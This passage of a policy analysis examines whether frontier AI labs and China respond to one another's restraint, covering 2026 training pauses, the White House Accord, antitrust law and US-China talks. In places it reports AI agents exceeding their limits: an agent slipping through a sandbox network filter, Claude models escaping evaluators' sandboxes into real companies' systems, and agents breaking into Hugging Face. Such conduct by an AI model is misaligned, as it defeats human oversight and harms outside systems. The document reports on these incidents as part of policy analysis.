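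The second pause began on September 20. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) describes how an agent assigned to look up information found a gap in its sandbox's network filter and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. The company stopped training its latest models, evaluating them, and running them with access to tools. ChatGPT and the service for outside developers kept running.

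OpenAI announced this pause on September 25 and ended it on October 1. On September 28 it also delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). On September 29 it launched new products at its developer conference, including a personal assistant.

These pauses required a sacrifice from OpenAI, unlike the statements of June and July. But the company was responding to failures in its own systems, and it said it would resume once it had better safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Repairing a leaking sandbox was in its own interest, so rivals could learn little from the pauses about whether OpenAI would hold back a system that worked.

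### Amodei's essay and the replies

On September 12 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps. First, every frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

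Amodei wanted embedded evaluators because they could verify a company's promise to go slower, though they would not slow anything down by themselves. They would check how the company trains its models as well as test the finished products. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well.

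*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports when rivals replied to Amodei's call for a slowdown, which he published at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns his AI lab, wrote "Dario is right". Musk had signed the 2023 letter but had not joined the industry's own calls for a slowdown. At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work. None of these replies included a commitment.

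Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, doesn't appear in that timeline. Later that month, at the White House, he said that companies had agreed to several layers of audits and controls, and stressed that the public needs to be confident the technology works as intended (Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

Altman's reply is poor evidence that Amodei influenced him. The day before the essay came out, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Altman had talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs. Altman had also told an interviewer before the essay that OpenAI would delay its share offering to focus on safety. Musk's reply is better evidence of influence, because he had not joined the industry's earlier calls but backed Amodei's within an hour. However, agreeing required nothing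 of him, so it is a poor guide to what he would do.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and behavior, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent board members oversee all this. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

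The Accord created no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, praised the companies for accepting responsibility (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The Accord sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects the race to continue.

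The Accord's outside auditors resemble Amodei's evaluators, but the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, while Anthropic's evaluators may publish their findings. A rival deciding whether to slow down can't rely on audit reports that it doesn't see.

Progress since then has mostly been administrative. The White House task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026). On December 3 its leaders and the companies set deadlines for four of the Accord's goals (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). The companies are to hire outside auditors by December 31 and have until January to set standards for their controls and arrange board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). The same six companies took part in the meeting (The Jerusalem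 Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*), so none had openly dropped out after two months.

### Amodei's second essay

By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. In his second essay, Amodei proposed laws requiring them, along with risk assessments, testing and audits. To address the speed of development, he also proposed preventing full recursive self-improvement and pacing the frontier as a whole. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps toward following these principles voluntarily and hoped to formalize them.

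He also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Five months earlier, in June, his company, Anthropic, had said it would expect to slow down or pause if its competitors verifiably did the same. The two statements are consistent if Anthropic would accept a short joint pause but not an open-ended one. Even so, a competitor that wanted to accept the June offer would have reason to ask whether it still stood.

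Limiting the pace of AI development also requires a way to measure it. On December 4 Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote that the company had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 computing operations. He attributed most of the recent progress to better algorithms. A law that limited only computing power could therefore fail to slow much of that progress.

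### Which steps rivals matched

| Step | Closest response from a rival | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic offers to pause if others verifiably do, June | Altman discusses a joint pause with his staff | Three months |
| OpenAI pauses some training, August | No matching pause announced | |
| OpenAI puts off its share offering, September | Anthropic carries on preparing its own | |
| Anthropic promises embedded evaluators, September | Five other companies agree to outside auditors or evaluators | 17 days |
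| Anthropic promises embedded evaluators, September | OpenAI starts a pilot with four outside groups | Two months |
| OpenAI pauses its most advanced training, September | No matching pause announced | |

The companies responded to the promise of outside scrutiny but not visibly to the pauses. Scrutiny is much less of a burden than lost time, since a company can welcome evaluators while training at full speed. During the Cold War, the superpowers likewise readily matched steps that required little sacrifice.

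OpenAI's pilot is the best evidence in the table that one company influenced another. Anthropic proposed evaluators who work inside the company, and OpenAI called its pilot "embedded assessments". A shared fear of accidents could lead two companies to want more outside testing, but it is less likely to lead them to the same arrangement in the same autumn. However, OpenAI also had some experience of its own to draw on. In August, before Anthropic promised anything, METR had published an investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI may already have been heading in this direction, and Anthropic's promise may only have sped it up.

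### Whether anyone slowed down while OpenAI paused

北京商报 reported that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, froze the setup of some reinforcement learning environments and paused non-essential training. The newspaper presented these steps as a remedy for Anthropic's own accidents, in which Claude models had escaped from outside evaluators' sandboxes and reached real companies' systems. It gave no dates for the steps, so they may not have overlapped with either of OpenAI's pauses.

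Google restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September, during OpenAI's second pause. But it did so because of what the finished model could do, which doesn't imply that Google slowed training.

Releases in the following weeks show no sign of restraint. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. Fable 5.2 scored 174 on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. That was five points above the previous record, set by GPT-6 Astra, which had come out about two months earlier. The record had been rising by about 14 points a year, a pace at which a five-point gain takes more than four months. METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in November that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

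Two models are too few to establish a new trend, and a company may finish much of the work on a model months before releasing it. If a developer started to slow its research in September, outsiders might not notice until 2027. But the figures do rule out an immediate effect of the September statements on what companies released.

OpenAI's pause was too short to show how rivals would respond to a serious one. At 14 points a year on Epoch's index, 11 days of progress is about 0.4 points, far too little to change anyone's position. OpenAI also didn't disclose the pause for the first five days, so a rival that wanted to match it had less than a week to decide. Osgood recommended giving advance notice and inviting rivals to reciprocate, but OpenAI did neither. No rival visibly sped up to take advantage of the pause.

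### Other reasons to agree

When several companies start to favor caution in the same month, they may be influencing one another or reacting to the same events. The most obvious shared cause is the Hugging Face break-in. Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind, the speed at which AI was now improving itself and the break-in. He thought a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed their own incidents by the time they signed the Accord, so they didn't need a competitor's example to see the problem.

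Politicians were also pressing the companies. Amodei published his essay 52 days before the midterm elections, while members of Congress were asking the Speaker of the House to keep them in session to deal with AI. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Political pressure explains the Accord better than Anthropic's example does, since a voluntary agreement with a sympathetic president is an attractive alternative to a law. It explains OpenAI's training pauses less well, because they followed particular accidents.

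A share offering could give a company reason to support a slowdown or to oppose one. Critics saw the June report as a way to build excitement before Anthropic went public, because warning that a product may soon improve itself also advertises it. Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies have to tell investors about serious risks, so the prospectus warning proves little about Anthropic's motives. Altman gave up an offering that year, which was a real sacrifice, although OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

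OpenAI was also short of computing power. In September it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan to preserve capacity for existing ones. A training pause could free some chips for customers, so it may have been a smaller sacrifice for the company than it seemed.

Employees probably mattered as well. The essay came days after an Anthropic employee resigned and accused industry leaders of "gambling with our lives" (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). The July statement had already shown that many researchers at competing companies wanted the option to slow down. The companies may have moved together because each faced similar pressure from its own employees.

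If shared causes explain most of the agreement, Anthropic has less influence over its rivals than the nine hours of September 12 suggest. But shared causes also improve the odds of a joint slowdown, because a company that knows the same events frightened its rivals has more reason to expect them to hold back.

### Could the companies just stop?

On the night of September 12, Sacks responded to chief executives who wanted the government to slow them down by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves voluntarily. If they didn't, he wrote, it would show that their appeals were a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

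Anthropic had already replied in June that pausing alone would only change who was in front. By November this fairly described its position. Epoch found that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2 eight days after Fable's release, so Anthropic could have lost the lead in public models by pausing for even a few weeks. But Anthropic was assuming that OpenAI would have carried on. By then OpenAI had twice paused some of its training, and its chief executive had raised the possibility of a joint pause. Anthropic could have tested its assumption without giving up much by announcing a two-week pause and inviting OpenAI to join.

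Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whose post Willison (2026) quoted in June, proposed a different kind of restraint, in which the lab with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research but everyone else could. Howard argued that the frontier would then stand still by definition. It could still move, though, because the leader could make progress with weaker tools, and a follower using the best model could overtake it. The rule would keep a leader from using its best model to extend its lead, but it would also bring the labs closer together, and in *Racing to the Precipice* closely matched rivals have the most reason to skimp on safety. Howard doesn't want to slow AI himself. He was pointing out that Anthropic could have taken this step and had chosen the opposite.

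The charge that rules protect incumbents is harder to dismiss. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every company slows down equally, the leader keeps its lead. Audits and evaluators also burden a small company more than one worth a trillion dollars. Anthropic rejects the accusation, and Amodei's proposals are aimed at the few companies at the frontier, which would spare most newcomers. A leader is also unlikely to accept a slowdown that would make it lose its lead, so it may agree only if the rules give it some protection. The companies behind it would then need another reason to accept, such as fear of the danger.

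Karpf objects to letting the industry decide its own pace. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, so he wants regulation to change those incentives instead of trusting the people who respond to them. Amodei's second essay partly answers this objection by asking for legislation, but the Accord leaves the companies to police themselves.

### What competition law allows

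Companies that wanted to slow down together would also have a legal problem, because in the United States the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits competitors from making agreements that restrain trade. Executives who fix prices or limit output together can go to prison. A court might treat a pact to slow research more leniently and weigh its harms against its benefits, but it might not accept safety as a benefit. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding because, the society said, low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that the society could not defend its rule by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

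Governments have also punished companies for agreeing to hold back a technology. The US Justice Department sued the major American carmakers in 1969, accusing them of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Those agreements made cars dirtier, and an AI pact would be meant to make AI safer, but both take the form of an agreement not to compete on technical progress.

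A company can still legally slow down by itself, and a rival can independently decide to follow. Companies can generally share information about security threats and develop safety standards together, as long as they don't use the meetings to agree on how fast each will go. They can also lobby together for a law that would slow them all.

Promising to pause if a rival does is legally riskier for a company than pausing unconditionally. The promise can look like an invitation to collude, and the Federal Trade Commission has brought cases over such invitations even when nobody accepted. American law therefore makes it risky to offer the kind of promise that, unlike unconditional restraint, can lead rivals to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma.

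Encouragement from the White House doesn't remove the risk. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defense from oil companies that had propped up gasoline prices with the knowledge of federal officials. The Accord is not a law, so it can't exempt its signatories from existing law. The present administration seems unlikely to prosecute them for holding meetings it requested, but states and private parties can also sue. Congress could grant an exemption. It did something similar in the Defense Production Act, which allowed medical suppliers to coordinate during the COVID-19 pandemic under a government-approved agreement.

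## Whether China's AI effort responds to American choices

Even if Congress let American companies agree to slow down, they would still face the objection that China would carry on. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made that objection in September 2026 when he ruled out a pause, adding that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). In June he had called a Chinese lead the biggest risk America faced on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Leopold Aschenbrenner had made a fuller case in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected the Chinese government to mount an all-out effort once it understood what superintelligence could do, and thought it could succeed by stealing American algorithms and building power stations and data centers faster than the United States.

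The objection combines three claims: that China is racing toward the same goal as the American labs, that it would continue if they slowed down, and that it would then gain a decisive lead. Any of these could be false while the others were true. China might continue but aim mainly to put AI into factories. Or it might want superintelligence but still slow down if it could no longer learn from American models.

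### Whether China wants the same thing

According to JPMorganChase, the United States expects the most capable models to bring a lasting strategic advantage, while China expects to gain more from widespread adoption and from building AI into physical systems. In August 2025 a Chinese planning official promised to avoid "disorderly competition" in AI, a month after President Xi Jinping had cautioned local governments against investing too much in it (Fortune (2025)). Both wanted to avoid a glut like the one in electric cars. The Chinese government would have had less reason to worry about overinvestment if it thought a few months' lead would decide everything.

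Some Chinese companies share the American labs' goal. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his company is trying to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that Alibaba was ultimately aiming for superintelligence. The Chinese government has aimed since 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, but there is little public evidence that it is organizing a rapid effort to build superintelligence. It might start one if it came to share Bessent's view of what winning would mean.

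### What the chip controls changed

In October 2022 the United States stopped companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. A year later it extended the ban to slower chips that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. These controls are the most direct American attempt to change the pace of Chinese AI.

China responded by spending more on its own chips. In May 2024 it set up the third phase of its national chip fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), roughly as much as the first two phases combined. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, points out that Beijing had launched the fund and its wider industrial policy years before the controls. So Chinese investment would probably have grown anyway, though perhaps not as quickly.

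In 2025, after Washington allowed Nvidia to resume selling some weaker chips to China, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying them. The regulators were apparently willing to slow China's AI labs in the short run to build up domestic chipmakers. This suggests that the Chinese government does not put speed above everything else.

The controls also made efficiency more valuable. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which exchanged data more slowly than the chips American labs could buy. Its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication, and scheduled the work so that chips could calculate while data was in transit. DeepSeek said the final training run cost under $6 million. Anthropic argues that efficiency multiplies computing power but can't replace it, and that labs with more chips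 can run more experiments and so find more efficiencies.

The controls' effect on the quality of Chinese models is harder to judge. Anthropic cites Chinese executives who name a chip shortage as a main constraint, including one who called the effect of American supplies "huge, really huge". But Chinese models have stayed fairly close to American ones, which Anthropic attributes to smuggled chips, rented data centers abroad and copying. Anthropic may be right, but its explanation makes the policy difficult to test, because one could credit the controls for a wide gap and blame loopholes for a narrow one.

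The chip controls show that China's speed is not fixed, but not how China would respond to American restraint, because withholding chips from a rival is not restraint. A developer with too few chips may train smaller models and still want to race as much as ever.

### How far behind China is

Epoch AI and Anthropic have both published estimates.

| Measure | Date | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Average lag of Chinese models since 2023, from Epoch AI | January 2026 | 7 months, varying between 4 and 14 |
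| Lead of the best American models, from Anthropic | May 2026 | At least several months |
| Computing power of the chips Huawei makes, as a share of Nvidia's, cited by Anthropic | Forecasts for 2026 and 2027 | 4%, then 2% |
| America's computing power compared with that of China's AI sector if controls tighten, cited by Anthropic | May 2026 | About 11 times |

Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and chose its figures for a paper that argues for tighter controls. The comparison with Huawei also makes Chinese labs look weaker than they are, because those labs also use Nvidia chips. According to the Financial Times, Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on American chips in Southeast Asia. American export law restricts chip sales but not remote access to chips.

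China's lag is shorter than its shortage of chips would suggest. Scott Alexander estimates that a tenfold advantage in computing power gives a lead of one to two years. Anthropic estimates that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping both copying and evasion of export controls. If the lead is now about seven months, Anthropic's estimate implies that those loopholes shorten it by 5 to 17 months. That is a guess about policies nobody has tried, but it suggests that China's speed depends heavily on what the United States does.

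A lead based on chips may be less secure than Anthropic suggested in May, when it wrote that most gains in capability had historically come from more computing power. In December its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, attributed most of the recent progress to better algorithms, which are easier to copy than chip factories.

Catching up is also easier than pulling ahead. A Chinese lab that caught up would have no leader to learn from, and would have to advance the frontier with far fewer chips. If American labs slowed down without stopping, China might catch up and then stay level. Amodei's rule that democracies should slow by no more than the length of their lead guards against China catching up at all, but Bessent's warning that nothing else would matter holds only if China pulls far enough ahead to dominate. Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, objects in *The Race to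 What?* (2026) that people who warn of a Chinese lead rarely specify which capability China would lead in, by how much or for how long. A country needs factories, minerals and trained soldiers, as well as a good model, to win a war with AI-guided drones.

### What Chinese developers would lose

Much American work reaches China legally. In 2017, Google published the transformer, the design behind most language models. DeepSeek built some of the smaller versions of its R1 reasoning model on Llama, which Meta had released openly. Ideas also reach the United States from China. Arbel and Tokson describe reports that Meta set up "war rooms" to work out how DeepSeek had built R1.

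Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs, is more contentious. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models. When American security agencies made similar accusations in September, China's commerce ministry called them groundless and described distillation as a normal technical and commercial matter (Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026)). Companies do routinely distill their own models, but the dispute is about distilling another company's models without permission.

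American restrictions can also lead researchers to take their knowledge to China. An article on the website of the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, at Fudan University in Shanghai, describes a professor who returned to China after a long career abroad, partly because Western countries were denying visas to more of his Chinese doctoral candidates.

How an American slowdown would affect Chinese developers depends on which activities slowed. If American labs continued their research but kept their best models private, Chinese labs would lose outputs to train on, and the American lead would probably widen. If American labs stopped their research but kept selling existing models, Chinese labs could keep learning from those models until there was little left to learn.

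Gan's formula estimates how long a lead would last if the leader stopped completely. A seven-month lead would last seven months if Chinese labs learned nothing from American ones, almost ten months if they got half of their progress that way, and about 14 months if they got four-fifths. Nobody has measured the true share. An American slowdown could also help Chinese labs, because if American labs bought fewer chips, the Southeast Asian data centers that serve Chinese companies might be able to buy more.

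An American slowdown would therefore probably slow China somewhat even if nobody in Beijing wanted to slow down. Bessent could still be right that China wouldn't choose to pause.

### How China answered the calls to slow down

Two days after Amodei's essay in September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance (Castillo and Chan, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). According to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026), an editorial in the Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, called the essay part of a "Cold War playbook". Some Western reports attributed that phrase to Beijing instead.

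These replies addressed a plan that combined restraint with efforts to stay ahead of China, so they shouldn't be read as a refusal to match American restraint. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) points out that Amodei had also urged Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access. His essay proposed that American companies slow down only as far as their lead allowed, and that the United States work to preserve that lead. A Chinese official had little to gain from welcoming this combination, whatever he thought about the dangers of AI. Around the same time, the head of China's Ministry of State Security called for faster work on a system for preventing and managing AI security risks.

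Chinese scholars had discussed a pause in more detail in June, after Anthropic offered to slow down if other labs verifiably did the same. In the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), five researchers questioned the timing, since the company had just filed to sell shares. They also doubted that anyone could verify a pause, particularly as American companies were moving advanced AI onto classified military networks that foreign inspectors could not access. They added that the technology might advance several generations while governments negotiated.

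Their main objection was that "no state is inclined to voluntarily restrict its capabilities". This view from Shanghai resembles Bessent's argument. He expects China to keep developing AI regardless of what America does, and they expect much the same of every major power, including America. Each side could hold its belief whether the situation is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game.

The Fudan researchers don't speak for the Chinese government, and other Chinese experts are more hopeful. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) cites a Chinese expert's warning of existential risk from models that deceive people, China's signature of the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, and a new Chinese association for AI safety. MIRI, an American research institute, campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, so it has a reason to look for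 such signals. These signals are evidence that some influential people in China take the danger seriously, but signing a declaration doesn't slow AI development.

### Rules that China made for itself

China has already delayed AI products for its own reasons. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but didn't open it to the general public until the end of August, after the government had approved it. That was nine months after ChatGPT's release. The government accepted the delay because it wanted control over chatbots' output.

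The rules that took effect that month apply to services offered to the Chinese public and exempt research that stays inside a company, so they can delay a release without slowing the training of the next model. The government has since required labels on AI-generated content and published guidance that covers the risk of losing control of AI.

Chinese labs have done less than American ones to test for catastrophic misuse. According to Anthropic, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations by 2025, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. In an American government test using a common jailbreaking technique, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures support the fear that a Chinese winner of the AI race would be less careful. But they date from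 a time when few people had asked Chinese labs to do better, and the Chinese government has shown it can make companies comply when it cares about a risk.

In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The ministry exempted technology that was already public and said one aim was to prevent misuse. The proposal may be partly a reply to American controls, since it would give Beijing a similar power to withhold technology. If so, China was responding to American behavior, but it was matching a restriction on trade rather than a restraint on development.

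### The incident hotline

In May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI (Malay Mail, 2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and China's State Council calls it AI.

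China's willingness to talk about accidents is weak evidence that it would be willing to slow down, because a warning does little to hurt either side's position in the race and could spare both a disaster.

Using the channel may be harder than creating it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify. By mid-November the governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A government that sends a warning may have to admit that one of its own companies has lost control of a model. Governments sometimes conceal accidents instead, as the Soviet Union did when it blamed contaminated meat for the Sverdlovsk anthrax deaths.

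In a speech that month, Bessent described a dialogue that would cover serious incidents and ways to test advanced models before release. It included no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026)). On November 19 Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. The United States had tightened its restrictions on chip exports just before the meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

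Bessent said the next day that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). In 2024, President Biden and Xi had agreed more narrowly that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. In public, at least, the American president was the one who refused broader limits in Shenzhen. Xi's appeal doesn't prove that he would accept a slowdown, because the country that is behind loses less by asking for restraint.

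### Holding the lead

Anthropic's paper on 2028 recommends closing the loopholes in chip controls, stopping unauthorized distillation and promoting American AI abroad. It describes two versions of 2028. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, which gives democracies time to set rules. In the other, Chinese labs are only a few months behind, so companies in both countries rush out products without enough testing, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of losing. The reasoning resembles that of *Racing to the Precipice*, in which closely matched teams take the fewest precautions.

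Anthropic also supports safety talks with Chinese experts and thinks the talks are most likely to succeed if the United States has a large lead. So it treats China's behavior as something the United States can influence. It expects that withholding chips will slow China's AI development and that negotiating while ahead will improve China's safety practices.

Negotiating from strength did not always work in the Cold War. The Soviet Union rejected President Johnson's 1964 proposal to freeze the number of strategic missiles, which would have left it far behind. It accepted limits in 1972, once it had caught up. A country that is far behind may think an agreement to slow down would keep it there.

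A lead in AI doesn't make anyone safer unless the leader uses it to slow down. If chip controls stay in place whatever China does, they give it no reason to be more careful. The United States could instead offer to relax some controls in return for restraint it could verify, but the chips it then sold could speed China up if the agreement failed.

A large lead may also frighten China into drastic action. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort. In the 2026 moratorium model, too, a country with a big lead has room to pause while the one behind keeps racing.

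### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using this danger to keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They argued that if one state tried to gain control of the world through superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. The rivals could use anything from covert cyberattacks to bombing data centers. They called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and recommended that governments make the threat clearer, agree on how it would escalate and build data centers away from cities.

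The threat of sabotage can deter even a rival that has no goodwill. In RAND's prisoner's dilemma, a country gets 7 if it accelerates while the other holds back, and 6 if both hold back. Suppose successful sabotage would reduce the 7 to 3, the payoff for being left behind. Accelerating then has a lower expected payoff than holding back if the chance of successful sabotage is above one in four.

But the side making the threat has to notice the other's project in time and know where to strike. Satellites can detect new buildings more easily than better algorithms, and a developer can spread its work across many data centers. Each government also has to judge when ordinary competition has become a bid for domination. If it decides this too early, it could start a war over a routine training run. Beijing might also mistake an accident for sabotage if agents like the ones that attacked Hugging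 Face broke into a Chinese data center. That risk is a good reason to have a working hotline.

### Talking a race into existence

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement that Wang bought the day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Addressed to the new president, it read "America Must Win the AI War". Less than two months later, Wang and his co-authors warned about what might happen if a country tried to win such a war.

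Some scholars think talk of an AI race with China helps create one. Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2022 that Americans had repeatedly overestimated their rivals, as they did with the German bomb and the missile gap, and had built more weapons as a result. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence of a Chinese dash for superintelligence, but that American leaders could provoke one by insisting it was already under way. Arbel and Tokson describe how this might happen. One country invests more because it believes it is in a race, the other sees the investment as a threat and responds, and the response seems to confirm the original belief.

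American talk can't be the only cause of the competition. China announced its goal of leading the world in AI five years before the chip controls, and before ChatGPT made the race a political slogan. Chinese officials also have more than words to react to, including lost chips, threats of sanctions and an order in June 2026 to cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models. But even if talk didn't start the competition, it could make each government more confident that the other will never stop. That can turn an assurance game, in which each side would hold back if it expected the other to, into a race that neither wanted.

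Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan, told a Chinese news site that if Washington took further measures against Chinese models, Chinese labs would stop organizing their work around catching up with America's closed models (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance). If she is right, harsher measures could make China less responsive to later American restraint, because its labs would have less to learn from American ones.

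### Telling a fixed rival from a responsive one

A few events would help to distinguish between the two.

| Event | What to expect if China is fixed | What to expect if it is responsive |
|---|---|---|
| American labs slow down and invite China to match them | Chinese labs keep to their schedules | Chinese labs slow down, or Beijing proposes terms |
| American labs restrict access to their best models | Chinese progress continues at the same rate | Chinese progress slows, because labs have less to copy |
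| A Chinese model causes a serious accident | Labs carry on as before | Beijing uses the hotline and limits similar work |

American companies began restricting some of their strongest models in 2026, so researchers can already look for an effect on Chinese models, though it will be hard to isolate. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, for example, Chinese labs could still learn from other American models, one of which soon came close to matching Mythos Preview.

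Outsiders could detect a matching Chinese slowdown more easily than the loss of spillovers from American labs. Suppose China is seven months behind and American labs work at half speed for six months. If Chinese labs don't react, the gap shrinks to four months. If half of their progress had come from learning from the Americans, the gap shrinks to about 4.6 months under Gan's assumptions, and the difference of about 0.6 months is too small to measure. If Chinese labs also work at half speed, the gap stays at seven months. Outsiders might still need several releases to confirm that, since Epoch's estimates of the lag have varied by ten months since 2023.

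Chinese spending could also mislead observers, because companies order chips and start building data centers long before they train a model. A lab that decided to slow down this month might still release a much stronger model next spring. Observers would learn more from new chip orders, the size of new training runs and instructions from regulators.

The most direct test would be for Washington to offer to slow down if China did. In 2026 it offered talks on risks and a way to report accidents, but it never publicly made that offer. It could propose, for example, that both countries limit their largest training runs for three months, with inspectors in the biggest data centers. China might refuse because it was determined to race, or because it distrusted the inspectors or the terms. A counterproposal would be more encouraging but not conclusive, since in 1961 the Soviet Union was still negotiating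 a nuclear test ban while it prepared to resume testing.
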